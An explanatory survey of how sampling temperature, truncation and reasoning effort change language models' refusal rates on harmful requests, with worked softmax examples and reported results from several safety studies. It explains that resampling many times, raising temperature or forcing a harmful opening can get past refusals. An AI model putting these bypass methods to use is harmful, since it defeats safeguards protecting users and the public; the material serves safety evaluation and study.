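# How sampling temperature and other decoding settings affect the safety behaviour of language models

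## How a language model picks its words, and the settings that change it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It replies to a prompt one small piece at a time. At each step there are thousands of possible next pieces, a few of them likely and most very unlikely, and decoding settings control how the software picks one. The best-known setting is temperature, which sets how random the choice is.

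Companies train their models to decline some requests, such as those for help building a bomb, and researchers test how reliably the models do so. Every test and every product runs at some temperature. If temperature alone can change how often a model gives harmful help, a company cannot rely on a test run at one setting when its product runs at another. Researchers need experiments to determine how large this effect is compared with the effect of choosing a different model or rewording the request. Interpreting the results requires some knowledge of what temperature does.

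### From a prompt to probabilities

The software first cuts the prompt into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. From this sequence the model computes one number for every token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits: raw scores for each possible next token, which can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wrote it with temperature in this form:

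`p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)`

Here z_i is the logit of token i, p_i is its probability, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. Hinton and colleagues, who raised T to help a small network learn from a large one, explain that T is normally 1 and that a higher value gives a softer, flatter distribution.

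Suppose a model receives a harmful request and can begin its reply with only three tokens: "Sorry" with a logit of 2, "Sure" with a logit of 1 and "Well" with a logit of 0. At T = 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so "Sorry" has a probability of 7.39/11.11, or 66.5%. Dividing by T = 0.5 doubles the logits to 4, 2 and 0, and the exponential then stretches them further apart. Dividing by T = 2 halves the original logits to 1, 0.5 and 0.

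| First token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| Sure | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| Well | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

The ranking is the same in every column. Temperature changes only the gaps between the tokens' probabilities. The odds of "Sorry" against "Sure" are about 7.4 to 1 at T = 0.5, 2.7 to 1 at T = 1 and 1.6 to 1 at T = 2. As T rises further, the probability of each of the three tokens approaches one third.

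Real vocabularies are much larger, which makes the flattening stronger. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) lists a model's probabilities for the word that completes a sentence about rainbows resulting from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. The probability of "light" falls from 98.3% at T = 1 to 34.4% at T = 3. At T = 3 the six most probable tokens together hold only about 54%, so nearly half of all draws would come from the rest of the vocabulary.

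### From probabilities to text

Once the model has computed the probabilities, the software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. It repeats this until the model produces an end marker or the reply reaches a length limit. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so a single unlikely draw can change the rest of the reply. If the first token is "Sure", for example, the model computes its next logits for a reply that already begins with "Sure". The opening seems to matter most for refusals. The method in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier evidence that safety training mainly shapes the first few tokens of a response.

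The simplest method is greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. In the example, it picks "Sorry" every time. A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software conventionally treats it as greedy decoding. In principle, the same prompt then always produces the same text, although tiny rounding differences in the hardware can still change the choice when two tokens are almost equally probable.

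All other methods draw at random, and most systems offer some form of truncation, which removes improbable tokens before the draw. The reason goes back to Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, who found that text drawn from the full distribution tends to fall apart. They blamed an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each with a low probability but together likely enough to derail a passage. Three truncation methods are common:

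- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. The set is small when the model strongly favours one token and large when many are plausible.
- Min-p, which Nguyen and colleagues introduced, keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's.

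After the cut, the software rescales the remaining probabilities so that they again sum to 1. In the rainbow sentence at T = 3, min-p keeps only "light" (80.9%) and "sunlight" (19.1%), while top-p also keeps "water", "a" and "moisture".

La Rosa (2026) points out in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* that the order in which temperature and truncation are applied matters for top-p and min-p. In the three-token example, with top-p at 0.9 and T = 2, if the software applies temperature first, "Sorry" and "Sure" sum to only 81.3%, so it keeps "Well" too. If it truncates first, it uses the T = 1 column, where the same two tokens reach 91.0%, so it drops "Well" before applying the temperature. The order doesn't matter for top-k, because temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens. Two experiments "at T = 2, top-p 0.9" may therefore draw from different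 sets of tokens.

The last setting is the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. With the same seed and otherwise identical conditions, the generator repeats the same sequence of random numbers. Changing the seed does not alter any probability. Researchers vary it to see how much the outcome depends on chance. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran every prompt with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for 20 responses per prompt.

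### Reasoning effort is a different kind of setting

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and their makers let users choose how much. OpenAI offers levels from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts all of them. Anthropic's *Effort* page describes its setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", so the level influences the length of the reasoning, which still varies with the problem. *BiasTrace* (2026), a study of biased outputs, reports that gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released for anyone to download, averaged 86 tokens of reasoning at medium effort and 24 at low effort, where more than half of the replies had no reasoning at all. On a 2025 mathematics competition, the same model's accuracy without tools rose from 50.4% at low effort to 92.5% at high effort, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

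Temperature rescales the logits that the model has already computed, while effort changes the text that comes before the answer, and therefore the logits themselves. The model may generate hundreds of tokens before the first word of its reply, and these can make "Sure" more likely than "Sorry", or the reverse. Temperature cannot change which of the two is more likely at any single step. Effort's effect on safety is separate from its effect on mathematics. In *BiasTrace*, medium effort led to fewer biased answers than low effort, but that result covers only one model and one kind of harm.

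An experiment that changes temperature and reasoning at the same time cannot separate their effects. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026), a study of strategic games, varied temperature from 0.25 to 2 with reasoning off, and separately compared reasoning on and off using the same model weights. The models answered in a single token with reasoning off, but when reasoning is on, the software also samples every reasoning token, so temperature affects many more choices.

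### Three behaviours, and the judge that labels them

Most of the evidence is about whether models comply with harmful requests. Larsen, for example, used 876 requests from two public test collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. A refusal is a response that declines the request, and the compliance rate is the share of responses that carry out the request.

A second group of studies looks at answers to moral questions. The model rates an act or chooses between two courses of action in a dilemma, and researchers record whether its answer changes when the setting changes. A changed answer is not necessarily worse, so these studies are less directly relevant to safety. A third group looks at risky or illegal choices in simulations. A prompt gives the model a role, such as an executive or a head of state, and researchers count how often it chooses the risky or illegal option.

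A letter or a number is easy to score. A free-text reply to a harmful request is harder because a judge, usually a second language model and sometimes a person, has to label it. Larsen's judge received the request and the response and was told to return exactly one of three labels: REFUSE for a clear refusal, PARTIAL for a hedged response with warnings, or COMPLY for substantive help. None of these labels fits gibberish, which becomes a problem at high temperatures. Instead of using a single judge, Howard and colleagues had three models vote and took the majority.

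The measured compliance rate depends on which model judges the responses. Larsen had two models label the same 35,005 responses. They agreed on 89.1% of them, with a kappa of 0.62 (kappa is agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). One judge labelled 5.6% of the responses as compliance and the other 8.3%.

Other audits had similar results. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight evaluators to 1,040 responses that two Llama models gave under an automated attack. The evaluators put the attack's success rate between 1.9% and 7.7%, while human labels put it at 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. All eight evaluators judged the attack to have failed in 918 responses and succeeded in 10. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes that humans had found. People also find partial answers hard to classify. In *Beyond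 Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labelled 240 responses and resolved their disagreements, but they classed only 132 as clear refusals or clear compliance, although the sample deliberately favoured contested cases.

The most critical study, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), checked model judges against 6,442 human-verified samples and found them only slightly better than chance on average. Its samples came from adversarial attacks, and plain requests like Larsen's are probably easier to label. Still, small differences between studies that use different judges mean little. Comparisons of temperatures within one study are more reliable if the judge errs equally often at each setting, but that is doubtful once the text starts to degrade.

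### The average rate and the consistency

A setting can change how often a model complies on average and how consistently it treats the same request from run to run. The usual measure of consistency is the flip rate, the share of prompts on which the verdict changes between runs or settings.

Take ten imaginary prompts and send each one twice, first at a low temperature and then at a high one.

| Setting | Prompts with compliance, run 1 | Prompts with compliance, run 2 | Compliance rate | Flip rate |
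|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 4 of 20 responses, 20% | 0 of 10 prompts, 0% |
| High temperature | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 4 of 20 responses, 20% | 4 of 10 prompts, 40% |

The model gives harmful help equally often in both rows. A tester who ran each prompt once would find all the prompts that fail at the low temperature but only half of those that fail at the high temperature. A setting can also raise the compliance rate without making any prompt flip between runs. If the model complied with prompts 1 to 5 in both runs, for example, the rate would rise to 50%.

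In one version of Foster's games, Gemma 4, a Google model, chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. Each action came first in half of the prompts, so the pooled figures look like an even split, even though anyone who saw the list could have predicted every choice.

Flip rates need more careful interpretation than compliance rates because they grow with the number of runs. If a model complies with a prompt with probability q, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing both compliance and refusal in n runs is 1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 0.1, that is 18% with two runs, 41% with five and 88% with twenty. More runs make the estimate of the compliance rate more precise but do not systematically raise or lower it.

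Larsen adds the Safety Stability Index, the share of responses to a request that receive the most common label. One request for copyrighted material drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 compliant ones, which gives an index of 11/20, or 0.55, and a compliance rate of 35%. The choice of labels also affects the flip rate, which across his four models was 24.9% with three labels, 17.8% when he counted partial answers as compliance and 11.4% when he counted them as refusals.

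A user who can press "retry" may need only one compliant answer in ten attempts. Howard and colleagues therefore report both the share of sampled responses that remain refusals and the share of prompts that produce at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples.

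## What the mathematics of temperature predicts about refusals

Suppose a language model's first token decides whether it refuses a harmful request, and only two tokens are possible: "Sorry", which begins a refusal, and "Sure", which begins a compliant answer. Real models are more complicated, but this case can be solved exactly, and where an experiment's results differ from the solution, one of the simplifying assumptions must be wrong.

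### One step with two outcomes

Let d be the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure". With only two tokens, the softmax simplifies to

`P(comply) = 1/(1 + exp(d/T))`

Only the gap d, the refusal logit minus the compliance logit, matters, because adding the same number to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. Refusal is more likely than compliance when d is positive, and less likely when d is negative. At T = 0, decoding is greedy, so the model always picks the option with the higher logit, however small the gap.

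| Gap d | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (firm refusal) | 0% | 0.03% | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| 0.5 (borderline refusal) | 0% | 27% | 38% | 44% |
| −1 (compliance more likely) | 100% | 88% | 73% | 62% |

Between T = 0 and T = 1, the compliance rate for the firm refusal rises by only 1.8 percentage points. The relative change is large, since 1.8% is more than fifty times the 0.03% rate at T = 0.5, and this matters to a company that receives millions of requests. At T = 2, compliance reaches about 12%. The formula depends only on the ratio d/T, so a gap of 4 at T = 2 gives the same odds as a gap of 2 at T = 1. To keep compliance at 1.8% at T = 2, the gap would have to be 8.

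The borderline refusal becomes inconsistent as soon as sampling starts. A tester using greedy decoding sees a refusal every time, but a user at T = 1 gets a compliant answer more than a third of the time. Most of this rise in compliance happens below T = 0.5.

In the last row, a higher temperature reduces compliance. Greedy decoding gives the harmful answer every time, while at T = 2 the model refuses in 38% of draws. Lowering the temperature makes the more likely outcome more certain, whether that is refusal or compliance, so a low temperature is not safer in general.

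The formula also limits how much temperature can change a prompt's compliance rate. Between T = 0 and T = 1, the rate can rise by almost 50 percentage points if the two logits are nearly equal. Between T = 1 and T = 2, it can rise by at most 15 points, when the logits differ by about 2.1. The same limits apply to an average over prompts. If a test shows a larger increase between T = 1 and T = 2, the cause must include something outside the two-outcome case.

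Researchers can apply the same softmax calculation to real logits. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) did this for questionnaire ratings, and the results agreed well with direct sampling.

### Why the rate cannot cross 50%

For a prompt with a positive gap d, raising T shrinks d/T towards 0, so exp(d/T) falls towards 1 and the denominator 1 + exp(d/T) falls towards 2. Neither reaches its limit, so the compliance rate rises steadily towards 50% but stays below it.

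If the gap is negative, the refusal rate rises towards 50% as temperature increases, and the compliance rate falls towards 50%. If the gap is zero, the refusal rate is 50% at every temperature above 0. Whatever the gap, the rate never reverses direction or crosses 50%.

This proof applies to a single prompt, but most tests report an average over many. Suppose a test has 60 prompts with a gap of 0.5 and 40 with a gap of −4. At T = 0 the model refuses the 60 and complies with the 40, so the average compliance rate is 40%. At T = 1 compliance has risen to 38% on the 60 prompts and fallen to 98% on the 40, which brings the average to 62%. At still higher temperatures the average falls back towards 50%. The average therefore crosses 50% and peaks, although the compliance rate on each individual prompt does neither.

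Researchers can rule this out by grouping prompts by the model's greedy answer. If the model refuses all the prompts in a group at T = 0, each prompt's rate rises but stays below 50%, and so does the average. Howard and colleagues based their main measure on the prompts that each model refuses under greedy decoding, and at T = 2 their seven models lost about 8% of those refusals on average. If the curve for such a group still peaks or crosses 50%, the explanation has to come from how real models produce text.

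### Many tokens instead of two

Most tokens in a real vocabulary make no sense as the start of a reply. A more realistic version of the firm refusal example keeps the gap of 4 and adds 50,000 unsuitable tokens, each with a logit 14 below that of "Sure".

| T | Refusal | Compliance | Unsuitable token | Compliance among sensible openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.97% | 0.03% | 0.00% | 0.03% |
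| 1 | 98.1% | 1.8% | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 1.5 | 72.6% | 5.0% | 22.3% | 6.5% |
| 2 | 13.7% | 1.9% | 84.5% | 11.9% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 99.0% | 20.9% |

Together, the unsuitable tokens take most of the probability as the distribution flattens. The compliance rate now peaks near T = 1.5 and then falls. The odds of "Sure" against "Sorry" are the same as in the two-outcome case, as the last column shows. Compliance falls above T = 1.5 because the model is ceasing to write sentences, not because it is becoming safer.

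The shape of a measured compliance curve therefore depends on how researchers count gibberish. If they keep it in the total, compliance rises with temperature and then falls. If they discard it, compliance keeps rising. If their judge labels it as refusal, the model looks safer at T = 3 than at T = 1. If they count everything that isn't a refusal as compliance, the model looks almost completely unsafe at T = 3.

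This collapse can be abrupt in a real model. Howard and colleagues ran a pilot with Llama-3.1-8B, using only its default truncation (top-p = 0.9). Their detector flagged 70.5% of completions as degenerate text at T = 1.5 and 99.97% at T = 2.

The example suggests why top-p alone fails here. At T = 2, "Sorry" and "Sure" together hold only 15.5% of the probability, so software that applies temperature first has to keep about 44,000 of the 50,000 unsuitable tokens to reach 90%. Top-k with k = 20 keeps only 18 of them, which together hold 0.2% after rescaling. This makes the text coherent again, but it does so for harmful answers as well as harmless ones, and compliance rises from 1.9% to 11.9%.

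The number of ways to begin each kind of reply matters too. Suppose there is one refusal opening, with a logit of 4, and 20 compliant openings, each with a logit of 0. The formula becomes

`P(comply) = 20/(20 + exp(4/T))`

which gives 0% at T = 0, 27% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 2. The rate crosses 50% at about T = 1.3 and approaches 95%, because at very high temperatures every opening is equally likely and 20 of the 21 are compliant. A model that always refuses in the same words is vulnerable in this way, and real refusals are often close to uniform. Of the 91 harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused under greedy decoding in one of Howard and colleagues' test sets, 87 drew a reply beginning "I'm sorry, but I".

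However, a model can still refuse in other words when its usual refusal becomes less likely. Howard and colleagues sorted 10,190 responses from the same model at each temperature, all to harmful prompts that it refused under greedy decoding. The share with a standard refusal opening fell from 72.5% at T = 1 to 47.3% at T = 2. Refusals in other words, such as a remark that breaking into a house is illegal, rose from 23.1% to 45.2%, while coherent answers that did not refuse rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%. Counting only responses with "Sorry" would therefore have greatly overstated the loss of safety.

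### How early tokens commit the rest of the reply

The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Training can therefore make the harmful answer rare by suppressing only its first token. Once that token appears, the rest of the answer is as likely as it was before the training.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) presents evidence that safety training does roughly this. The study compared chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma with the base versions, which had no safety training. Given 330 harmful requests, the Llama chat model began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma chat model began 96.7% with "I am unable".

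The researchers then forced the base models to begin their replies with a refusal. Without a forced opening, the Llama base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. The rate fell to 5.4% when the reply had to begin "I cannot fulfill", and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model could already continue a refusal once given the opening, so safety training needed to add little more than the opening itself.

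To see where training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues compared the chat and base models' next-token probabilities at each position in harmful answers. The KL divergence between the two, which is zero when distributions are identical and grows as they differ more, was much higher over the first few tokens than later. When they began the Llama chat model's response with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful text in 42.1% of cases. With the first forty tokens, it did so in 57.0%.

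For sampling, this splits the compliance rate into two parts. Let s be the chance that a reply opens without refusing, and r the chance that the model returns to a refusal afterwards:

`P(comply) = s × (1 − r)`

A higher temperature raises s when refusal is the more likely opening, but how much harm follows depends on r. For a firm refusal at T = 2, s is 11.9%. If the model then continues harmfully in 42.1% of cases, as the Llama chat model did after five tokens copied from a harmful answer, the compliance rate is 5.0%. If it never recovers, the rate is 11.9%. These figures are only illustrative, because five such tokens push the model towards a harmful answer more strongly than one stray "Well" does.

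Qi and colleagues tried to raise r directly by further training the Llama chat model on 256 harmful requests. In half of the training draws, the model had to refuse after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The rate of harmful continuations after five tokens of a harmful answer fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. They also ran an attack that samples replies under varied temperatures, top-k and top-p values. Its success rate fell from 54.9% to 11.3% on one set of requests and from 84.3% to 1.0% on another. This is good evidence that the early tokens matter for sampling, but it doesn't isolate the effect of r, because the other half of the training draws were ordinary refusals with no harmful opening, which may have lowered s as well.

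Qi and colleagues attribute training's failure to reach past the opening of a reply to the training examples. People who write example answers do not naturally begin with bomb-making instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own replies, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover.

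According to *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), training has little left to adjust once a refusal has begun, because the base model already gives the rest of it high probability. A small change in a token's logit changes its probability p in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The paper proves that if every later token has a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of the probabilities at those positions, which training uses to adjust the model, stays below a constant times √(2ε).

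Lyu and colleagues' measurements support the tendency more than the theorem. In two Llama base models, the average next-token probability rose sharply after the first positions of both refusals and harmful answers, then levelled off. They treat values of around 0.5 as high for ordinary text, where many wordings are possible. But when the probability is 0.5, ε is also 0.5, so √(2ε) equals 1 and the bound rules out very little.

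*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) traces the cause to how models are trained on sequences. An early token is part of the context for every later prediction, so it receives training signal from many terms in the loss, while a late token mostly affects its own term. Either account would explain why r tends to be low, though neither gives a value for it.

The opening of a refusal usually takes several tokens, and the model can depart from the refusal at any of them. If the chance of departing is e at each of k tokens, the chance of departing somewhere is 1 − (1 − e)^k. Howard and colleagues found that 43% of Qwen2.5-7B's samples at T = 2 departed from the greedy refusal's wording within four tokens, which is equivalent to about 13% per token. Nearly half of those samples still opened with a recognised refusal in different words, so the model departs from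 the most likely wording much more often than from the refusal itself.

Newer evidence supports the idea that a reply's opening determines whether the model refuses, but also qualifies it. Howard and colleagues found that only 31 of 8,512 greedy refusals by seven models (0.36%) opened as if complying and declined later. However, the decision seems to be present before the first word. A simple classifier, given a model's internal activity at the last token of the prompt, could predict whether the greedy reply would refuse. It scored at least 0.992 for every model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a random draw produces "Sure" instead of "Sorry", the model's internal activity still reflects that the request is harmful.

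*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that this kind of signal grows stronger as a harmful reply gets longer. The signal is clear only when researchers insert the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, and is much weaker in the ordinary tokens of the reply. The model therefore has the information it would need to recover, but makes little use of it during normal generation. Training can change that. Across three models, the method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 to 9.0, from 3.3 with a standard training method. Two models with the same first-token gap may thus have quite different compliance rates at the same temperature.

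### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning changes the gap between "Sorry" and "Sure", so the compliance rate becomes an average over all the reasoning texts the model might sample.

One extra step is enough to break the proof. Suppose the reasoning consists of a single verdict, "suspicious" or "harmless", and the logit of "suspicious" is 0.5 higher. After "suspicious", refusal leads by 0.5. After "harmless", compliance leads by 4. Greedy decoding picks "suspicious" and then refuses, so the compliance rate at T = 0 is 0%. At T = 1 the calculation is:

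- "Suspicious" has a probability of 62%, and the model then complies in 38% of cases, which contributes 23.5 points.
- "Harmless" has a probability of 38%, and the model then complies in 98% of cases, which contributes 37.1 points.

The total is 61%. It rises to 63% at T = 2, then falls back towards 50% at higher temperatures. The model always refuses this single prompt at T = 0, yet the total passes 50% and peaks without any gibberish. The same can happen without reasoning whenever one token in a reply changes the odds of a later one.

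If the answer follows the verdict closely, the result is much simpler, because compliance depends mainly on which verdict the model samples rather than on the first word of its reply. With a lead of 4 for "suspicious" and a gap of 8 in favour of the answer that agrees with the verdict, the compliance rate is 1.8% at T = 1 and 13.3% at T = 2, close to the original figures for a firm refusal.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a similar model, which was trained to assess a request and commit to a decision before replying. The trained and untrained versions differed throughout the assessment, most of all near the decision token, and the difference gradually disappeared afterwards. Overwriting the decision could make the reply either safer or less safe. Randomly sampling the wrong decision should have much the same effect.

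Ordinary reasoning runs to hundreds of tokens and may not contain one clear decision. Many different lines of reasoning could lead to the same refusal, which would make the outcome more stable than any single token. Or one unlikely statement early in the reasoning could lead the model to treat the request as harmless. Both are mathematically possible, so only experiments can show which is more common.

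### The chance of at least one failure in n draws

If the model complies with a prompt with probability p, it fails to comply in one draw with probability 1 − p. The chance that it never complies in n independent draws is (1 − p)^n, and the chance that it complies at least once is therefore

`P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n`

For the firm refusal at T = 1, p is 1.8%. If a tester draws 50 replies (n = 50), the chance that none is compliant is (1 − 0.018)^50, or about 40%, and the chance that at least one is compliant is about 60%.

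| Firm refusal, d = 4 | 1 draw | 10 draws | 50 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| T = 1 | 1.8% | 17% | 60% |
| T = 2 | 11.9% | 72% | 99.8% |

An attacker would need about 2,070 draws at T = 0.5 for a 50% chance of success, 39 at T = 1 and 6 at T = 2. At T = 0, repeating the request does not help in principle. The formula also assumes that each attempt uses the same prompt. If a user asks again in the same conversation, the earlier refusal becomes part of the prompt and changes the logits.

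The formula applies to one prompt, and using the average rate across prompts as p gives too high a result. Qwen2.5-7B's average rate of coherent non-refusals at T = 2 was 6.2%. If every prompt had that same p, 47% of prompts would get at least one coherent non-refusal in ten draws. If the model instead always answered 6.2% of the prompts and never answered the others, the figure would be 6.2% for any number of draws. Howard and colleagues measured 25%, on a slightly larger set that included some harmless prompts the model had refused. The non-refusals were therefore concentrated in some of the prompts but not confined to a fixed few, as one would expect if the model refuses some prompts firmly and borderline ones less consistently.

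## Tests of harmful requests at temperatures from 0 to 1

In the two-outcome model, a firm refusal stays almost certain from T = 0 to T = 1, but a borderline one becomes inconsistent as soon as sampling starts. If most requests in a test draw firm refusals, raising the temperature to 1 should therefore change the outcome for a minority of requests and leave the average compliance rate roughly unchanged. The available experiments, mostly on small open models, broadly fit this pattern.

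### A sweep of four open models

Larsen tested Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B from Alibaba, and Gemma 3 12B from Google. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each model answered 876 harmful requests at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, with five seeds at each temperature, which makes 70,080 responses. Larsen switched off top-k and top-p, so only temperature and seed varied among the decoding settings. He used no system prompt (standing instructions a developer can place before the user's message) and cut replies off at 512 tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance.

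The middle columns of this table give the flip rate at each temperature. The flip rate here is the share of requests that received more than one label across the five seeds. The last column gives the share of all responses that were refusals.

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | Refusals, all temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 78.6% |
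| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 79.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 92.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 81.3% |

The average flip rate rises from 7.8% at T = 0 to 19.4% at T = 1. About half of that increase occurs by T = 0.3, as one would expect if borderline requests are responsible. Llama's rate keeps rising until T = 1, while Qwen 3's barely changes after T = 0.3.

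A model can be consistent without being cautious. Gemma changed its verdict least often, but it also had the lowest refusal rate. Qwen 3 refused far more often than the others, but across all 20 responses it changed its verdict on 27.8% of requests, compared with 18.3% for Gemma.

A flip rate treats a request with one odd response in the same way as a request with an even split. Larsen's Safety Stability Index separates the two:

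`SSI(p) = max_c(n_c)/N`

Here n_c is how many of the N responses to prompt p have label c. The index is 1 when every response has the same label and approaches one third when the three labels are equally common. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index over 20 responses is below 0.8, meaning that fewer than 16 of them have the same label.

When he calculated the index separately at each temperature, its average over the four models fell from 0.977 at T = 0 to 0.942 at T = 1. This means the share of responses whose label differed from the most common one for that request rose from 2.3% to 5.8%.

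This is a small effect, although it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Larsen used a Friedman test, which ranks the four temperatures by stability for each request and checks whether the rankings agree. The test gave χ² = 396.81, with p below 0.001. The strength of the agreement is Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect):

`W = χ²/(n(k − 1))`

With k = 4 temperatures and n = 3,504 (876 requests on each of four models), W is 0.038. With so many cases, even a weak tendency produces a tiny p-value. W is low partly because about three quarters of the cases received the same label in all 20 responses, so the four temperatures tied in those cases.

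### Flips at temperature 0 and disagreements between judges

Greedy decoding should give a flip rate of zero, but the measured rates at T = 0 range from 4.9% to 12.0%. Larsen found that Llama's five greedy responses were identical character for character for 73.4% of requests, compared with only 17.6% for Qwen 2.5. He attributes the differences between repeated responses mainly to rounding on the graphics processors.

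The judge also caused some of the flips. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, but the judge still assigned more than one label for 9 of these requests, so at least 9 of the model's 81 flips at T = 0 came from the judge alone. Llama had 1 such case in 643. Larsen had left the judge, Claude, at its default temperature of 1.0, so its labels were also sampled at random. The judge must also have caused some of the flips at higher temperatures.

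A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled the responses of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5. It agreed with Claude on most responses (kappa 0.62). Claude chose the more compliant label in 3,078 of the 3,813 disagreements. The most common disagreement (1,580 cases) was over responses that Llama 3.1 70B labelled as refusals and Claude labelled as partial answers.

Larsen then repeated the analysis using only responses on which both judges agreed. The flip rate over all temperatures fell from 26.8% to 17.5% for these two models. He warns against treating the 9.3-point drop as judge error, because the filter also discards responses that really were borderline and keeps any mistakes that both judges made. Much of the inconsistency remains after filtering, but its exact size depends on the judge.

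### The requests that waver

Larsen sorted the requests into harm categories by matching keywords. Requests for copyrighted material were the least stable, with an average index of 0.568 and 89.3% of the 112 requests below the 0.8 threshold. The model complied with them 45.9% of the time. Hacking requests had an average index of 0.862, and 22% of the 118 were unstable. Misinformation requests had an average of 0.822, and 20% of the 30 were unstable. Self-harm requests had an average of 0.990 and none was unstable, but 15 requests are too few to rule out occasional instability.

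Larsen plausibly attributes the difference to safety training that is clear about self-harm but less clear about where the boundary lies for copyright. This affects how much weight to give the headline flip rates. About 100 copyright requests were unstable. For Llama 3.1 8B, with Llama 70B as judge, about 125 of all 876 requests were unstable, so copyright probably accounts for most of them. Inconsistent refusals to reproduce protected passages are a less serious problem than inconsistent refusals of requests about explosives. Still, roughly a fifth of the hacking requests were also unstable, and the keywords left 292 requests without a specific category.

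Other features of the wording predicted stability only weakly. Requests with an obvious warning word such as "bomb" or "hack" were slightly more stable (a correlation of 0.18), and requests of several sentences were slightly less stable (−0.21). A classifier that combined such features scored 0.73 at identifying unstable requests, where 0.5 is chance.

Within each model, requests with higher compliance rates were also less stable, with correlations between −0.47 and −0.70. This is partly a result of how the index is calculated. A request that the model always refuses has an index of 1, and each compliant answer lowers the index until compliance becomes the most common label. Since these models refuse most requests, more compliance usually lowers the index.

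### The average compliance rate

Compliance did not rise along with flips. With Llama 70B as judge, Llama 3.1 8B complied in 5.9% of responses across all four temperatures. Its lowest rate, 3.0%, came at T = 1, where its verdicts were least consistent.

Larsen cautions that the model may not have become safer. Sampling at T = 1 without truncation can produce less coherent text, and an incoherent reply gives no useful help. His three labels cannot show whether this happened, because the judge has to assign incoherent text to one of them. Another possible cause is that sampling lowers compliance on any request where the greedy answer is compliant, and the copyright requests probably include many of those.

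Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) had already found little change in the average compliance rate in *SORRY-Bench*. Their test has 440 unsafe instructions, ten in each of 44 categories. Their judge counted a response as compliance if it contained substantial content that directly helped with the request, even with a disclaimer. The rates are much higher than Larsen's because the categories range from child-related crimes to legal advice, which most models give freely.

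The main results come from a single response to each instruction, usually at T = 0.7. To check whether chance affected these results, Xie and colleagues ran the test three times on 26 open models and found that compliance rates hardly varied between runs. They also retested six models with greedy decoding.

| Model | Compliance at T = 0.7 | Compliance with greedy decoding | Difference in points |
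|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | 23% | +1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 36% | +1 |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | 21% | +3 |
| Vicuna 7B | 32% | 37% | +5 |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 65% | −2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | 65% | −3 |

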